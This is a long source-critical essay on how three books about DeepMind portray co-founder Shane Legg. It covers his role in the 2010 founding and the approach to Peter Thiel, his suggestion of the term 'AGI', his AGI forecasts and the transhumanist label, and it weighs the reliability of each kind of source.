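# Shane Legg in the Histories of DeepMind: "Genius Makers", "Supremacy" and "The Infinity Machine"

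## The books and how they know what they report about Legg

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Legg still works there as Chief AGI Scientist. He is also a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on advanced AI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported the institute's launch in September 2026.

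Three journalists have told DeepMind's story in books: Cade Metz in *Genius Makers* (2021), Parmy Olson in *Supremacy* (2024) and Sebastian Mallaby in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Legg appears in all three but is not the main character in any of them. Each book's account of him depends on whom the author set out to write about and who was willing to talk.

### Career and vocabulary

Legg earned his first degree at the University of Waikato and a master's at the University of Auckland. His master's thesis was on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. He then wrote software for several companies, including Webmind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

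Legg later did his doctorate under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Hutter had devised AIXI, an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's scheme from prediction to action. AIXI weighs every computable account of its surroundings, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful because it precisely defines a maximally intelligent machine. Legg finished his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008. After a finance fellowship in Lugano, he took a research post in the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL). He met Hassabis at UCL in 2009.

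Three terms recur in writing about Legg. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks a person can, rather than one narrow task. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes irreversible.

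People who write about DeepMind do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Interviewed on the podcast Keen On America in November 2024, Olson described AGI as AI that "surpasses our brains", which is closer to superintelligence. When her host suggested that consciousness was part of the idea, she replied that definitions differ. Mallaby's subtitle includes the phrase "quest for superintelligence", though the library summary of his book describes Hassabis's vision as one of AGI. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which Legg signed with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg told the Financial Times around the same time that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin noted. So an author who writes that the founders wanted to build AGI may mean a machine as able as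 a person or one far more able than any person. That ambiguity matters a good deal when discussing how dangerous Legg thought the machine would be.

### Three authors, three subjects

Metz, a technology correspondent for The New York Times, called *Genius Makers* a book "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it" in his acknowledgments, as quoted in a review also titled *Genius Makers*. Most of these people are the researchers behind deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The most prominent is Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. He and two students built an image-recognition program so much better than its rivals that large technology companies bid for their services, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million.

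Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, a digest of an interview with Metz, retells that auction and gives Hinton and Hassabis as its examples of the creators readers need to understand, but does not mention Legg. The reviewer who quoted the acknowledgments listed him last of the eleven researchers who follow Hinton. Legg's training helps explain his low place. He came to AI through the theory of ideal agents, so a history of the people who made neural networks work has less reason to include him than almost anyone else on that list.

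According to the publisher's description of *Genius Makers* at Barnes & Noble, Metz conducted "hundreds of interviews". That figure covers the whole field, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and doesn't show whether he interviewed Legg. Metz has the advantage of having published in 2021, before ChatGPT, so neither he nor the people he interviewed could reshape the story of 2010 to fit ChatGPT and what followed.

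Olson, a Bloomberg columnist who had earlier reported for The Wall Street Journal, built *Supremacy* around a rivalry, which Publishers Weekly summarised as the competition between Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her own digest of the book, she called the pair "two utopian dreamers". She said on Keen On America that the first half follows the two men's lives and careers, a section in the middle deals with the ethics of AI research, and the last quarter is close to a polemic. Any account of Legg as a person is probably in the first half, alongside those of Hassabis and Altman.

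Her access to DeepMind was nonetheless good. At the Journal she had been the first to report the founders' secret attempt to gain independence from Google. Legg also talked to her, and on the podcast she attributed a detail of the founding to "what Shane Legg told me". She is the only one of the three authors whose own published remarks establish that Legg was a source.

In the same interview, Olson made two errors about Legg's history. She dated DeepMind's sale to Google to 2015, and she said Legg did a doctorate at UCL, but he was a postdoctoral researcher there. Both are slips of speech, and the printed book may well have them right, but they are a reason to trust an author's spoken summary less than her text.

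Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote something closer to a biography in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The book has an introduction, twenty chapters, an epilogue and forty pages of references. Legg and Suleyman presumably join the story in the fourth chapter, "The gang of three", which comes just before "Founding DeepMind".

Mallaby drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and also on Suleyman, Hinton and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page *The Infinity Machine*. The Council's longer notice, *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, adds unnamed academic mentors and business partners. Neither notice names Legg, though he could be one of the business partners, and it would be odd if a biographer with this much access to Hassabis had never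 approached him. A story about Legg in this book may therefore come from Legg himself, or from Hassabis or Suleyman, who fell out and went on to run competing AI efforts at Google and Microsoft.

Reviewers have mostly trusted Mallaby's research but disagreed about his sympathies. *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, judged most of the book carefully researched, but noted that he wrote "Future of Life Institute" where he meant Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The mistake is small, but a history of Legg's ideas needs the most care when it covers organisations concerned with the long-term risks of AI. The blogger millicosm, in *Book Review*, complained that Mallaby blames Google for Hassabis's failures. Mallaby spent thirty hours with Hassabis, which may have made him more sympathetic.

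### Four kinds of evidence

Statements about Legg in this literature have four kinds of origin, and they do not deserve equal trust.

Some of what the books report about Legg comes from quotations he gave to an author. He told Olson, for example, that the founders did not feel able to discuss AGI on UCL's premises and so met at a nearby restaurant. Nobody is better placed to know, but this is a recollected quotation, meaning one given to an author years after the event rather than recorded at the time. Legg was speaking more than a decade later, when AGI had gone from a fringe idea to the declared aim of some of the world's richest companies. That change gives a founder some reason, perhaps without noticing it, to remember himself as an outcast who was right.

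Not every interview has this weakness. The LessWrong reviewer quoted Hassabis telling Mallaby "This is wartime" about five months after ChatGPT became popular. Hassabis was describing a contest still under way, and he could not yet know how it would turn out.

Other quotations come from earlier publications. Constantin, for example, recently reprinted Legg's remark to the Financial Times that a proposal by Dario Amodei, who runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". Such quotations are the best evidence of what Legg thought at a given moment, because the date is fixed and anyone can check the wording. But the second writer chooses which fragment to quote, and often leaves out the question that prompted it. The wording can also change. When Olson recalled on air a comment by Hassabis about Suleyman, which she had read in an article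 she attributed to Metz, she warned that she was "completely paraphrasing". Her recollection also shows that these authors read one another. If two of the books quote the same remark from the same old interview, they provide only one source for it, even if the books look independent.

Company histories get much of their colour from unnamed former colleagues. On Keen On America, Olson repeated a description of Suleyman as a "Pied Piper" and said people had told her that twenty minutes with him was enough to make them want to join. Such testimony can be franker than anything a founder will say on the record, but readers cannot tell how many people said it, when they left or on what terms. It also favours charismatic people, because they leave their colleagues with more stories than quiet people do.

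The last kind is the author's own characterisation. In the same conversation, Olson described Hassabis and Suleyman as the charismatic figures inside DeepMind and Legg as "a little bit more in the background". Her impression is some evidence, because she had interviewed him and many people around him, but there is no event or document that another writer could check.

A reviewer's words are easy to mistake for the book's. The reviewer millicosm, for example, wrote that Legg's opinions about AI were "odder and ballsier" than Hassabis's. The phrase is evidence of how Mallaby's portrait of Legg strikes a reader, and it should not be quoted as Mallaby's judgment, much less as a fact about Legg.

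Which kind of source to prefer depends on the claim. For Legg's beliefs at a particular date, something he published or said in print at the time should count for more than anything he told an author later. For private conversations before 2010, recollection may be the only source, and the useful test is whether two participants with different interests remember the same thing.

### The third founder

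An interviewer asking Olson about DeepMind's origins named Suleyman as Hassabis's co-founder, and Olson had to add Legg. Legg is often left out, mostly because the books centre on other people. *Genius Makers* is a history of deep learning, *Supremacy* is about the rivalry between two chief executives, and *The Infinity Machine* is a life of Hassabis. Legg's work is also part of the reason. By 2017 his job as DeepMind's chief scientist included overseeing recruitment, deciding where the company should direct its research, and leading its work on AI safety. These duties were influential, but they gave writers few scenes like the matches played by Hassabis's machines or Suleyman's quarrels.

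Reviews of Mallaby's book suggest that Legg, as a secondary character, tends to appear when Hassabis needs something. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) listed him among the loyal and talented friends Hassabis could call on. millicosm joked that the book has three protagonists, all of them Demis Hassabis, and introduced Legg as Hassabis's link to a circle of people who took superhuman AI seriously. Nearly all of Legg's actions in that retelling take place before the first investor signs. He reappears only in the closing verdict, as someone who had believed in AGI long before he met Hassabis. The LessWrong review never mentions Legg, although it covers DeepMind's funding, sale and safety board and gives Suleyman his own section.

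Two distortions are likely to follow. First, the portrait is most detailed around 2010 and thin for the years since, although Google has owned DeepMind for most of Legg's time there. Second, authors contrast the founders with one another. In millicosm's summary, each man gets one trait: Legg talks about radical life extension, Hassabis dreams of solving protein folding, and Suleyman finds out that nurses need better pagers. Legg's is the strangest, and a reader who knows him only from such a comparison would not guess that he had spent years on the mathematics of prediction, or that he would run a research organisation's safety work.

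All three books also predate recent changes at DeepMind. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. The DeepMind Institute opened the following month with Legg as its managing editor. Its launch essay has three signatories, so it is hard to say which sentences are his, and the institute's disclaimer distinguishes its essays from Google's official view. Still, the essay states a current position on AGI that Legg has signed, without a biographer choosing what to quote.

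## Legg as a founder: the meetings, the Summit and the first money

In every account of DeepMind's founding, Hassabis wants the company and does most of the talking when the founders look for money. The accounts differ more on Legg's role. In Olson's account, he supplied conviction and, more usefully, the contacts that led to Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire who became the first large investor. Readers of Mallaby's book report a similar story, with one more person in the chain of contacts. An earlier magazine article describes the approach to Thiel without mentioning Legg.

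### The first meeting

Legg's thesis supervisor suggested that he talk to Hassabis, who was finishing a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL, according to *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy* (Olson, 2025). Hassabis recalls in the book that he had found a kindred spirit, someone who already saw this work as one of the most important things a person could do.

It isn't obvious why Hutter, Legg's supervisor in Switzerland, would have thought of a neuroscience student in London. Olson, or whoever told her the story, may instead have meant someone who oversaw Legg's later research at UCL.

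Other writers give the place but don't mention the supervisor. An April 2026 chapter summary of *The Infinity Machine* says Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at UCL's Gatsby Unit. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, also places the meeting at UCL. Mallaby said in an interview about his book that they met at an AI safety lecture, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). These accounts could all be true if the supervisor gave the two men a reason to talk and the lecture gave them the opportunity. If they did meet at the lecture, they met through a shared interest in the dangers of AI as well as in building it, though one line in a digest of a spoken interview is weak evidence for that.

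Legg may not have been Hassabis's first choice. In millicosm's retelling of Mallaby, Hassabis turned to Legg because David Silver, a university friend who had worked with him at Elixir, Hassabis's failed games studio, still felt burned by the experience. Silver later joined DeepMind and helped the company master Atari games.

The summary of Mallaby's chapter on the founders credits Hassabis with the vision and a theory of intelligence drawn from neuroscience, Legg with understanding what a successful AGI would mean for humanity, and Suleyman with knowing how institutions worked. This seems to undersell Legg by making his contribution mainly a sense of the stakes. He had also spent his doctorate on defining general intelligence, which was obviously useful to a company that proposed to build it.

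### Lunch at Carluccio's

The founders developed their plans over lunch, at first at UCL. Hassabis invited Suleyman, whom he had known since Suleyman was a teenage friend of Hassabis's brother George. Suleyman was 25, had dropped out of Oxford and had already set up a firm that helped to resolve disputes. According to Olson, he was won over by Hassabis's idea of a powerful AI that could work on all kinds of problems, and by Legg's belief that such an intelligence could cope with almost any challenge.

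Olson gives Legg a part in recruiting Suleyman, the third founder. In the summary of Mallaby's chapter, Hassabis reportedly pitched the company to Suleyman over a game of poker, and Legg has no part in it. Olson also mentions poker, but in an earlier episode, when Suleyman and the two Hassabis brothers went to Las Vegas for a tournament and shared their winnings. Suleyman may well have heard the idea more than once, or someone may have combined two memories.

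The three then moved their lunches to a branch of the Italian chain Carluccio's, the restaurant Legg told Olson about, so that nobody would overhear their crazy-sounding plans. Olson writes that AI had gone through several cycles of excitement and disappointment, and that by 2009 most researchers had dismissed the idea of a machine with human-level intelligence. Anyone who proposed to build one risked ridicule.

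Olson relies on the restaurant anecdote again in her chapter on Sam Altman, to show how respectable AGI had become by the time he took an interest in it. There is no particular reason to doubt that the lunches happened, but the motive for them is less certain. Three people planning to start a company have ordinary reasons not to discuss it in front of colleagues, so embarrassment about AGI may not have been their only motive.

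### A company rather than a university

In Olson's account, Hassabis persuaded Legg that they could not build AGI with a university's resources. Hassabis, then in his early thirties, thought they would be past fifty before academia gave them what they needed, and that he could do most by founding a company. Olson adds that ambitious scientists spent more than half their time applying for grants, and that most universities lacked the computing power for advanced machine learning.

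Legg's own writing from the period suggests he needed less persuading than this implies. In 2009 he published a blog post about how to fund safe AGI, part of which a LessWrong user later reprinted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. Legg criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group he thought would trust only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought "betting on one horse" like this would almost certainly fail. He proposed that the institute become "a kind of AGI VC company", which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

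The post does not contradict Olson. An organisation that invests in other people's teams is different from a single-team startup like DeepMind, and Legg could have favoured the first while still expecting to do his own research at a university. He also met Hassabis in 2009, so their conversations may have influenced the post. But the post shows that Legg was thinking about AGI in terms of investors and competing teams before DeepMind existed. Hassabis probably persuaded him to join a particular company, rather than to accept the idea of private funding.

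Hassabis became chief executive. The founders hired one of Elixir's best programmers and rented an attic across the road from UCL. Legg then largely drops out of Olson's account of how the founders settled the company's purpose. She describes an early argument between Hassabis and Suleyman, and doesn't give Legg a side in it. Hassabis's slogan was to solve intelligence and then solve everything else. Suleyman had an employee change the second half to using intelligence to make the world a better place, and Hassabis told the employee to change it back.

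### The approach to Thiel

British investors offered the founders between £20,000 and £50,000 for a stake, far too little to hire the specialists they wanted. According to Olson, investors in Britain preferred startups with a quick route to profit, such as apps for trading shares. The founders decided to look for funding in Silicon Valley.

Legg recalls that the founders needed someone crazy enough to fund a company trying to build AGI. The investor had to like extremely bold projects and be able to part with a few million without much worry. He also had to be willing to ignore expert opinion, because every professor Hassabis spoke to told him not to even think about it.

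Thiel met all these conditions. He backed the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on advanced AI, and enjoyed disagreeing with other investors. Hodson reports that Thiel told the 2009 Summit his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive.

Olson describes what followed in some detail:

1. In June 2010 Legg received an invitation to speak at that year's Summit. The event took place on August 14 and 15 at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco, according to the announcement *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco*.
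2. The founders decided to use the talk to reach Thiel, whom they expected to find in the front row. Legg asked the organisers to give half his time to Hassabis, so that Thiel would hear about AGI, and about the brain as a model for it, from a former chess champion.
3. Hassabis went on stage trembling with nerves. He looked out at several hundred people and saw that Thiel wasn't in the hall.
4. Legg then received an invitation to a party at Thiel's house in the San Francisco Bay Area, and arranged for his partners to come too.
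5. At the party Hassabis got talking to Thiel about chess. He suggested that the game had stayed popular for centuries partly because the knight and the bishop are so well balanced, which creates a kind of asymmetric tension.
6. Thiel was interested, and asked him to come back the next day and make a proper pitch. He went on to invest £1.4 million.

The last sum is between 28 and 70 times what the British investors had offered.

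The chess remark is the best-known part of the story and the part that deserves the most caution. Olson writes that Hassabis has told it to the press many times, and that in his telling the subject came up as if by accident, but that he already knew Thiel had been one of the best players in the United States under the age of thirteen. He probably prepared the remark, and may have improved its wording in retelling it. The remark only got Hassabis a meeting, and he could not have made it to Thiel without the speaking slot and party invitation that Legg had secured earlier.

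### Who had the contacts?

In Hodson's article, by contrast, Hassabis "had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit", and the lecture was an excuse to get one minute with Thiel. Legg appears only later, as someone who joined as a co-founder.

Hodson and Olson could both be right if Hassabis spent a year trying to get in and finally did so through Legg. Hodson gives Hassabis's talk its own title, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", which is a little surprising for half of another person's slot, though organisers may well list two talks when they split a slot.

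Where the two accounts conflict, Olson's seems better sourced. Olson had talked to Legg, while Hassabis refused to be interviewed by Hodson, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously. Legg has some interest in a story in which his contacts matter. But Mallaby relied heavily on Hassabis, who has no such interest, and also credits Legg with bringing the founders to the Summit, according to millicosm's summary. Mallaby could have taken this from Legg or from Olson's book, so the agreement isn't conclusive, but Hassabis had plenty of chances to object.

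In Mallaby's version, as millicosm tells it, Legg introduced Hassabis at the Summit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who then introduced the pair to Thiel. Olson's version has no go-between; Legg gets the party invitation, and Hassabis starts the conversation with Thiel himself. Perhaps Yudkowsky made the introduction at the party and Olson left him out. If he made it somewhere else, one of the two accounts is wrong about the first contact with Thiel. Olson also puts all three founders at the party, while millicosm mentions only Hassabis and Legg.

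In both versions, though, the route to Thiel starts with Legg, and Hassabis makes the pitch. Reviewers of the English edition of *Supremacy* took the same point from it. NBR's *The two men who created artificial intelligence* says Legg "provided the link" to American money.

### The money

Olson's scene at the party makes the investment look like Thiel's personal decision. Mallaby has given more credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. According to Shortform's *The Tim Ferriss Show* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Nosek championed the deal when most investors considered AI a dead end, and Thiel's contribution was to give his partners the freedom to make such bets. This doesn't rule out the chess conversation, but it suggests that someone other than Thiel also had to be convinced.

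Thiel's later decisions fit Legg's view of the kind of investor they needed. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book says that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably found the second reason bizarre for 2012.

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Olson gives the same figure for Thiel. Her book came out five years after Hodson's article, and both writers mention Hassabis's dark red jumper at the Summit, so she may have used his article here. I would treat the £1.4 million as one well-reported figure rather than two independent ones.

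The founding date is also unclear. Olson describes the company's name, first hire and attic office before she describes the Summit, which suggests that the founders already had a working company when they went to California. Hodson dates the official founding to November 15, 2010, three months after the Summit. He also says that Hassabis's opening slide carried the DeepMind logo, and that this was the company's first public appearance. So the founders had a name and a plan by August, but perhaps not yet much of a company.

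Olson also counts Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, among DeepMind's first investors alongside Thiel. Tallinn corrected a similar claim in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that he took no part in the first round, but that his fund invested in the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Legg does not appear in Olson's account of how Tallinn came to invest. Tallinn walked up to Hassabis after hearing him speak at a conference in Oxford, and they kept talking over Skype. By 2012 Hassabis was meeting investors without Legg's help. That year he met Elon Musk at a private conference that Thiel had organised, which helped lead to Musk's investment.

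## Legg as a believer in AGI: the term, the forecast and the label of transhumanist

Olson writes that few people believe in AI as keenly as Legg, and that his ideas about its future went further than even Hassabis's. She credits him with naming AGI, reports that he expected computers to overtake people around 2030, and places him closer than his co-founders to the extreme ideologies surrounding the technology. Other records support her on the name and the date, with some corrections, but his closeness to those ideologies is harder to establish.

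### Who named AGI?

In Olson's account, Ben Goertzel emailed Legg and several other scientists to ask for help with a book title. He needed a term for AI with human abilities, and Legg wrote back suggesting "artificial general intelligence". Olson thinks the word "general" was important because a human brain can do sums, peel an orange and write a poem, while engineers could build a machine to do any one of these fairly well but not all of them.

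Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, tells nearly the same story. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, with the provisional title "Real AI". He later told MIRI, the research group formerly called the Singularity Institute, that he thought this title too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He didn't want Kurzweil's term "strong AI" either. It implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

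Olson introduces the email after mentioning the contacts Legg made during his doctorate, but Goertzel already knew him as a former employee. She also writes that the term impressed Goertzel enough for him to use it, but he remembers being lukewarm about it and choosing it because the other suggestions were worse.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase before Legg, in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks. Goertzel learned of the article only years after choosing his title. Gubrud's definition, which a contributor to AI Stack Exchange quotes in part, covers systems that can do the work of human brains in industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle, whether or not they are conscious or modelled on the brain. That is close to the modern meaning, so Gubrud had the concept as well as the words. Legg could easily have arrived at the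 phrase independently, since it only adds the ordinary adjective "general" to the name of the field.

Gubrud therefore has the earliest known use of the term, and Legg suggested it to Goertzel, who made it common. Goertzel put it on the cover of a book, which he dates to 2005, and kept using it. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also credits Legg and Goertzel but dates the popularisation to 2007. Olson is right that Legg proposed the term, but she goes too far when she calls AGI a new concept of his. She acknowledges elsewhere that the idea of a machine with human abilities had been around for decades.

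Legg's suggestion of a title is only weak evidence that he believed in AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), a short history of the term, nonetheless describes him as apparently the key person who brought the old habit of promising that human-like machines were imminent into the newly successful field of deep learning. It attributes the habit partly to the marketing power of "AGI". As evidence it cites Legg's suggestion to Goertzel and a quotation from *Genius Makers*, in which Legg told Metz how AI researchers regarded the subject around 2007. Legg was therefore a source for Metz, as he was for Olson.

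The marketing explanation fits later years better than Legg's early ones. Olson writes that AGI still invited ridicule in 2009, and Legg later called it "a fringe term not that long ago". It would have been an odd brand for anyone who wanted to impress other researchers at the time.

### Kurzweil's book and the date

Olson traces Legg's belief to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would one day have free will and emotional and spiritual experiences. Legg found the book in a shop at 27 and read it in one sitting. He couldn't stop thinking about Kurzweil's forecast that powerful AI would arrive by the end of the 2020s. Computing power and data were growing exponentially, and if that continued, computers would eventually surpass people. The dotcom bubble had just burst, which made further growth hard to believe in, but Legg told Olson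 he had expected sensors to supply more and more data for training models.

Legg gave a fuller version in October 2023 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said he had formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He reasoned that more computing power and data would raise the value of any algorithm that could use both, so researchers would have a strong incentive to look for such algorithms. Better algorithms would in turn make more computing power and data worth paying for. To get a date, Legg asked when developers could train a model on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. The trends pointed to the 2020s, and he thought training at that scale would eventually unlock AGI.

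Olson leaves out the algorithms, which makes Legg's argument look weaker than it was. Faster hardware doesn't produce intelligence by itself, but Legg had a reason to think someone would find a way to use it. His threshold of a lifetime's data is less convincing. By 2023 he thought developers had reached it, but he also told Patel that their models lacked anything like episodic memory, which lets people learn a specific fact quickly and remember it the next day. He expected a solution to require changes to their architecture but saw no big obstacles.

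Patel also read out a 2011 blog post in which Legg forecast human-level AGI with "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". Legg assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene. He wrote that he was "once again" leaving the forecast unchanged, so he must have held it for some time.

The 2028 date is the mean of Legg's log-normal distribution, whose long tail of late dates pulls the mean above the median, the date by which he gave AGI an even chance. On a logarithmic scale, the median is two-thirds of the way from the mode to the mean, which puts it at about 2027. Legg told Patel in 2023 that he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, so his median had slipped by about a year in twelve years. Olson's "around 2030" is a reasonable rounding, although she applies it to computers becoming smarter than people, and Legg's post was about their becoming as capable.

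Legg's forecast has been impressively stable, but he reached it after reading Kurzweil and accepting two of his premises. His date was almost the same as Kurzweil's, so the two forecasts should count as roughly one, even though Legg worked through the reasoning himself.

### What Legg expected to arrive

Legg's 2008 thesis is more useful for understanding what he meant by machine intelligence than for dating it. He wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, human or not. An agent's universal intelligence is its performance summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

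Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An agent that plays excellent chess but can do nothing else scores badly, because it succeeds in only a tiny share of the environments.

Legg acknowledged to Patel that the measure has two problems. Nobody can compute K exactly, and its value depends on which machine runs the programs, a choice the theory leaves open. Legg responded by taking human intelligence, in the kind of environment people live in, as the natural reference point. By 2023 he defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. He would accept a machine as AGI if it passed a very broad set of tests and people then tried and failed to find an ordinary cognitive task on which it fell short.

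The thesis also gave Legg a reason to take large language models seriously. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal predictor with search and a reward signal added. If the theory is a good guide, anyone who builds an extremely good predictor of sequences has already solved much of the problem. Legg told Patel he thought this was happening with foundation models. Olson introduces the thesis only as a dissertation on machine superintelligence, so her readers learn much more about Kurzweil's influence on Legg than about Hutter's.

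Legg has since divided AGI into stages. He talked to the mathematician Hannah Fry in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode of December 11, 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he said a minimal AGI could handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and artificial superintelligence would go beyond that. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

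Minimal AGI is roughly what Legg had called AGI in 2023, so he had not made his forecast easier to fulfil. But the definition in the DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which he signed nine months later, requires all the capabilities of the human brain, which sounds more like full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, the gap he expects between the two would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Quoting the essay's definition alongside the 2028 date therefore makes Legg seem several years more optimistic than he is.

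In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had both just announced that AGI was here, citing OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Legg disagreed. He thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

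### Three founders, three motives

Olson writes that the founders shared a mission but had their own reasons for it. Hassabis wanted to go down in history for fundamental discoveries about the universe, and Suleyman hoped to solve social problems. Olson writes that Legg moved among people who sought the closest possible interaction between humans and AGI, but she doesn't give his own aim here.

Olson's evidence for the other two is also more direct. Suleyman pressed Hassabis to read *The Ingenuity Gap* by Thomas Homer-Dixon, who argues that modern problems are becoming too complex for people to solve. Someone who overheard them told Olson that Hassabis said Suleyman was missing the bigger picture. A colleague from DeepMind's early days recalled long discussions with Hassabis about whether AGI could reveal where people come from and what God is. Mallaby describes a similar motive in less religious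 terms. tianpan.co (2026) quotes Hassabis's phrase "the screaming mystery" of the universe, meaning questions such as why anything exists and how consciousness arises.

This makes it hard to see Legg as clearly the most ideological founder. One of Olson's sources said that Hassabis's main motivation for building AGI was the search for God. Olson also writes that Kurzweil's ideas captivated Hassabis when he was young, so an early enthusiasm for Kurzweil doesn't distinguish the two men. Legg wasn't necessarily the most impatient founder either. Close colleagues told Olson that around the time of the sale to Google, Hassabis was determined to solve the puzzles of AGI within five years, well before the date Legg had forecast.

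The reasons Legg himself gives in public are fairly conventional. He told Patel that human-level AI would transform the economy, because machines could do the cognitive work people do now, and that it would matter philosophically. He also said he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind.

### The transhumanist label

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond current human physical and mental limits. Olson's definition, in the English text on Goodreads' *Supremacy Quotes*, is less neutral. She writes that the basic premise of transhumanism is that "the human race is currently second-rate". She adds that science might turn people into a more intelligent and longer-lived species, and perhaps let them meld their minds with computers. Plenty of people would like a longer life or a better memory without considering humanity second-rate, so someone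 could be a transhumanist in the ordinary sense but not in hers.

Olson, citing former colleagues of Legg, reports that transhumanism particularly attracted him. She uses its history to help explain why people who build AI sometimes ignore the harm it does now. The biologist Julian Huxley, a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society, adopted the word "transhumanism" after the Nazis had discredited eugenics. Decades later, its followers combined it with the idea of a technological singularity. Some came to believe that scientists had a moral duty to build AGI as fast as possible, because it would bring about a posthuman utopia and might let them live forever. Olson argues that people in such a hurry will take shortcuts, and that their products may hurt particular groups or escape control. She adds that visions of trillions of future digital people draw attention away from people alive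 today.

The argument is plausible for someone who holds these beliefs. The philosopher Émile Torres makes a broader version of it in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calling a group of related ideologies a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI. But according to Globaia, a website that describes the same ideologies, not everyone working on AGI subscribes to them, and many researchers have never heard of them. Legg had certainly heard of them, but Huxley's eugenics doesn't show whether he subscribed to them.

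The direct evidence that Legg was attracted to transhumanism comes from colleagues whom Olson doesn't name or count. The people around him are further evidence. Goertzel was an enthusiast for the singularity, and Legg came to speak at the Singularity Summit because his ideas had caused a stir among people who expected a singularity. Mallaby's book may offer some independent support, since it left the reviewer millicosm with the impression that Legg talked about radical life extension, a standard transhumanist hope. Together, this evidence makes the attraction quite likely, but it falls well short of showing that Legg thought he had a duty to hurry. Olson's examples of people who signed up to have their brains or bodies preserved after death are Altman and Thiel, not Legg.

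Metz's material is more practical. Olson draws on *Genius Makers* for her account of Google co-founder Larry Page's visit to DeepMind's office before the sale. Hassabis showed Page a program that had taught itself the Atari game Breakout. Legg then explained how the same methods might train a robot to find its way around a house, or an artificial agent to master English. He was clearly thinking far beyond Atari, but neither example was posthuman.

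In his interview with Patel, Legg said he took two points from Kurzweil, the growth of computing power and the growth of data. Neither implies that people should merge with machines. Legg did give present harms little attention. Asked about the years up to 2028, he mostly predicted impressive applications and briefly acknowledged that there would be some misuse. But Patel had asked about AGI, and a researcher can overlook present harms without being a transhumanist. Olson herself attributes the view that working on current problems was pointless to Hassabis, and she portrays him as keeping his distance from the ideologues.

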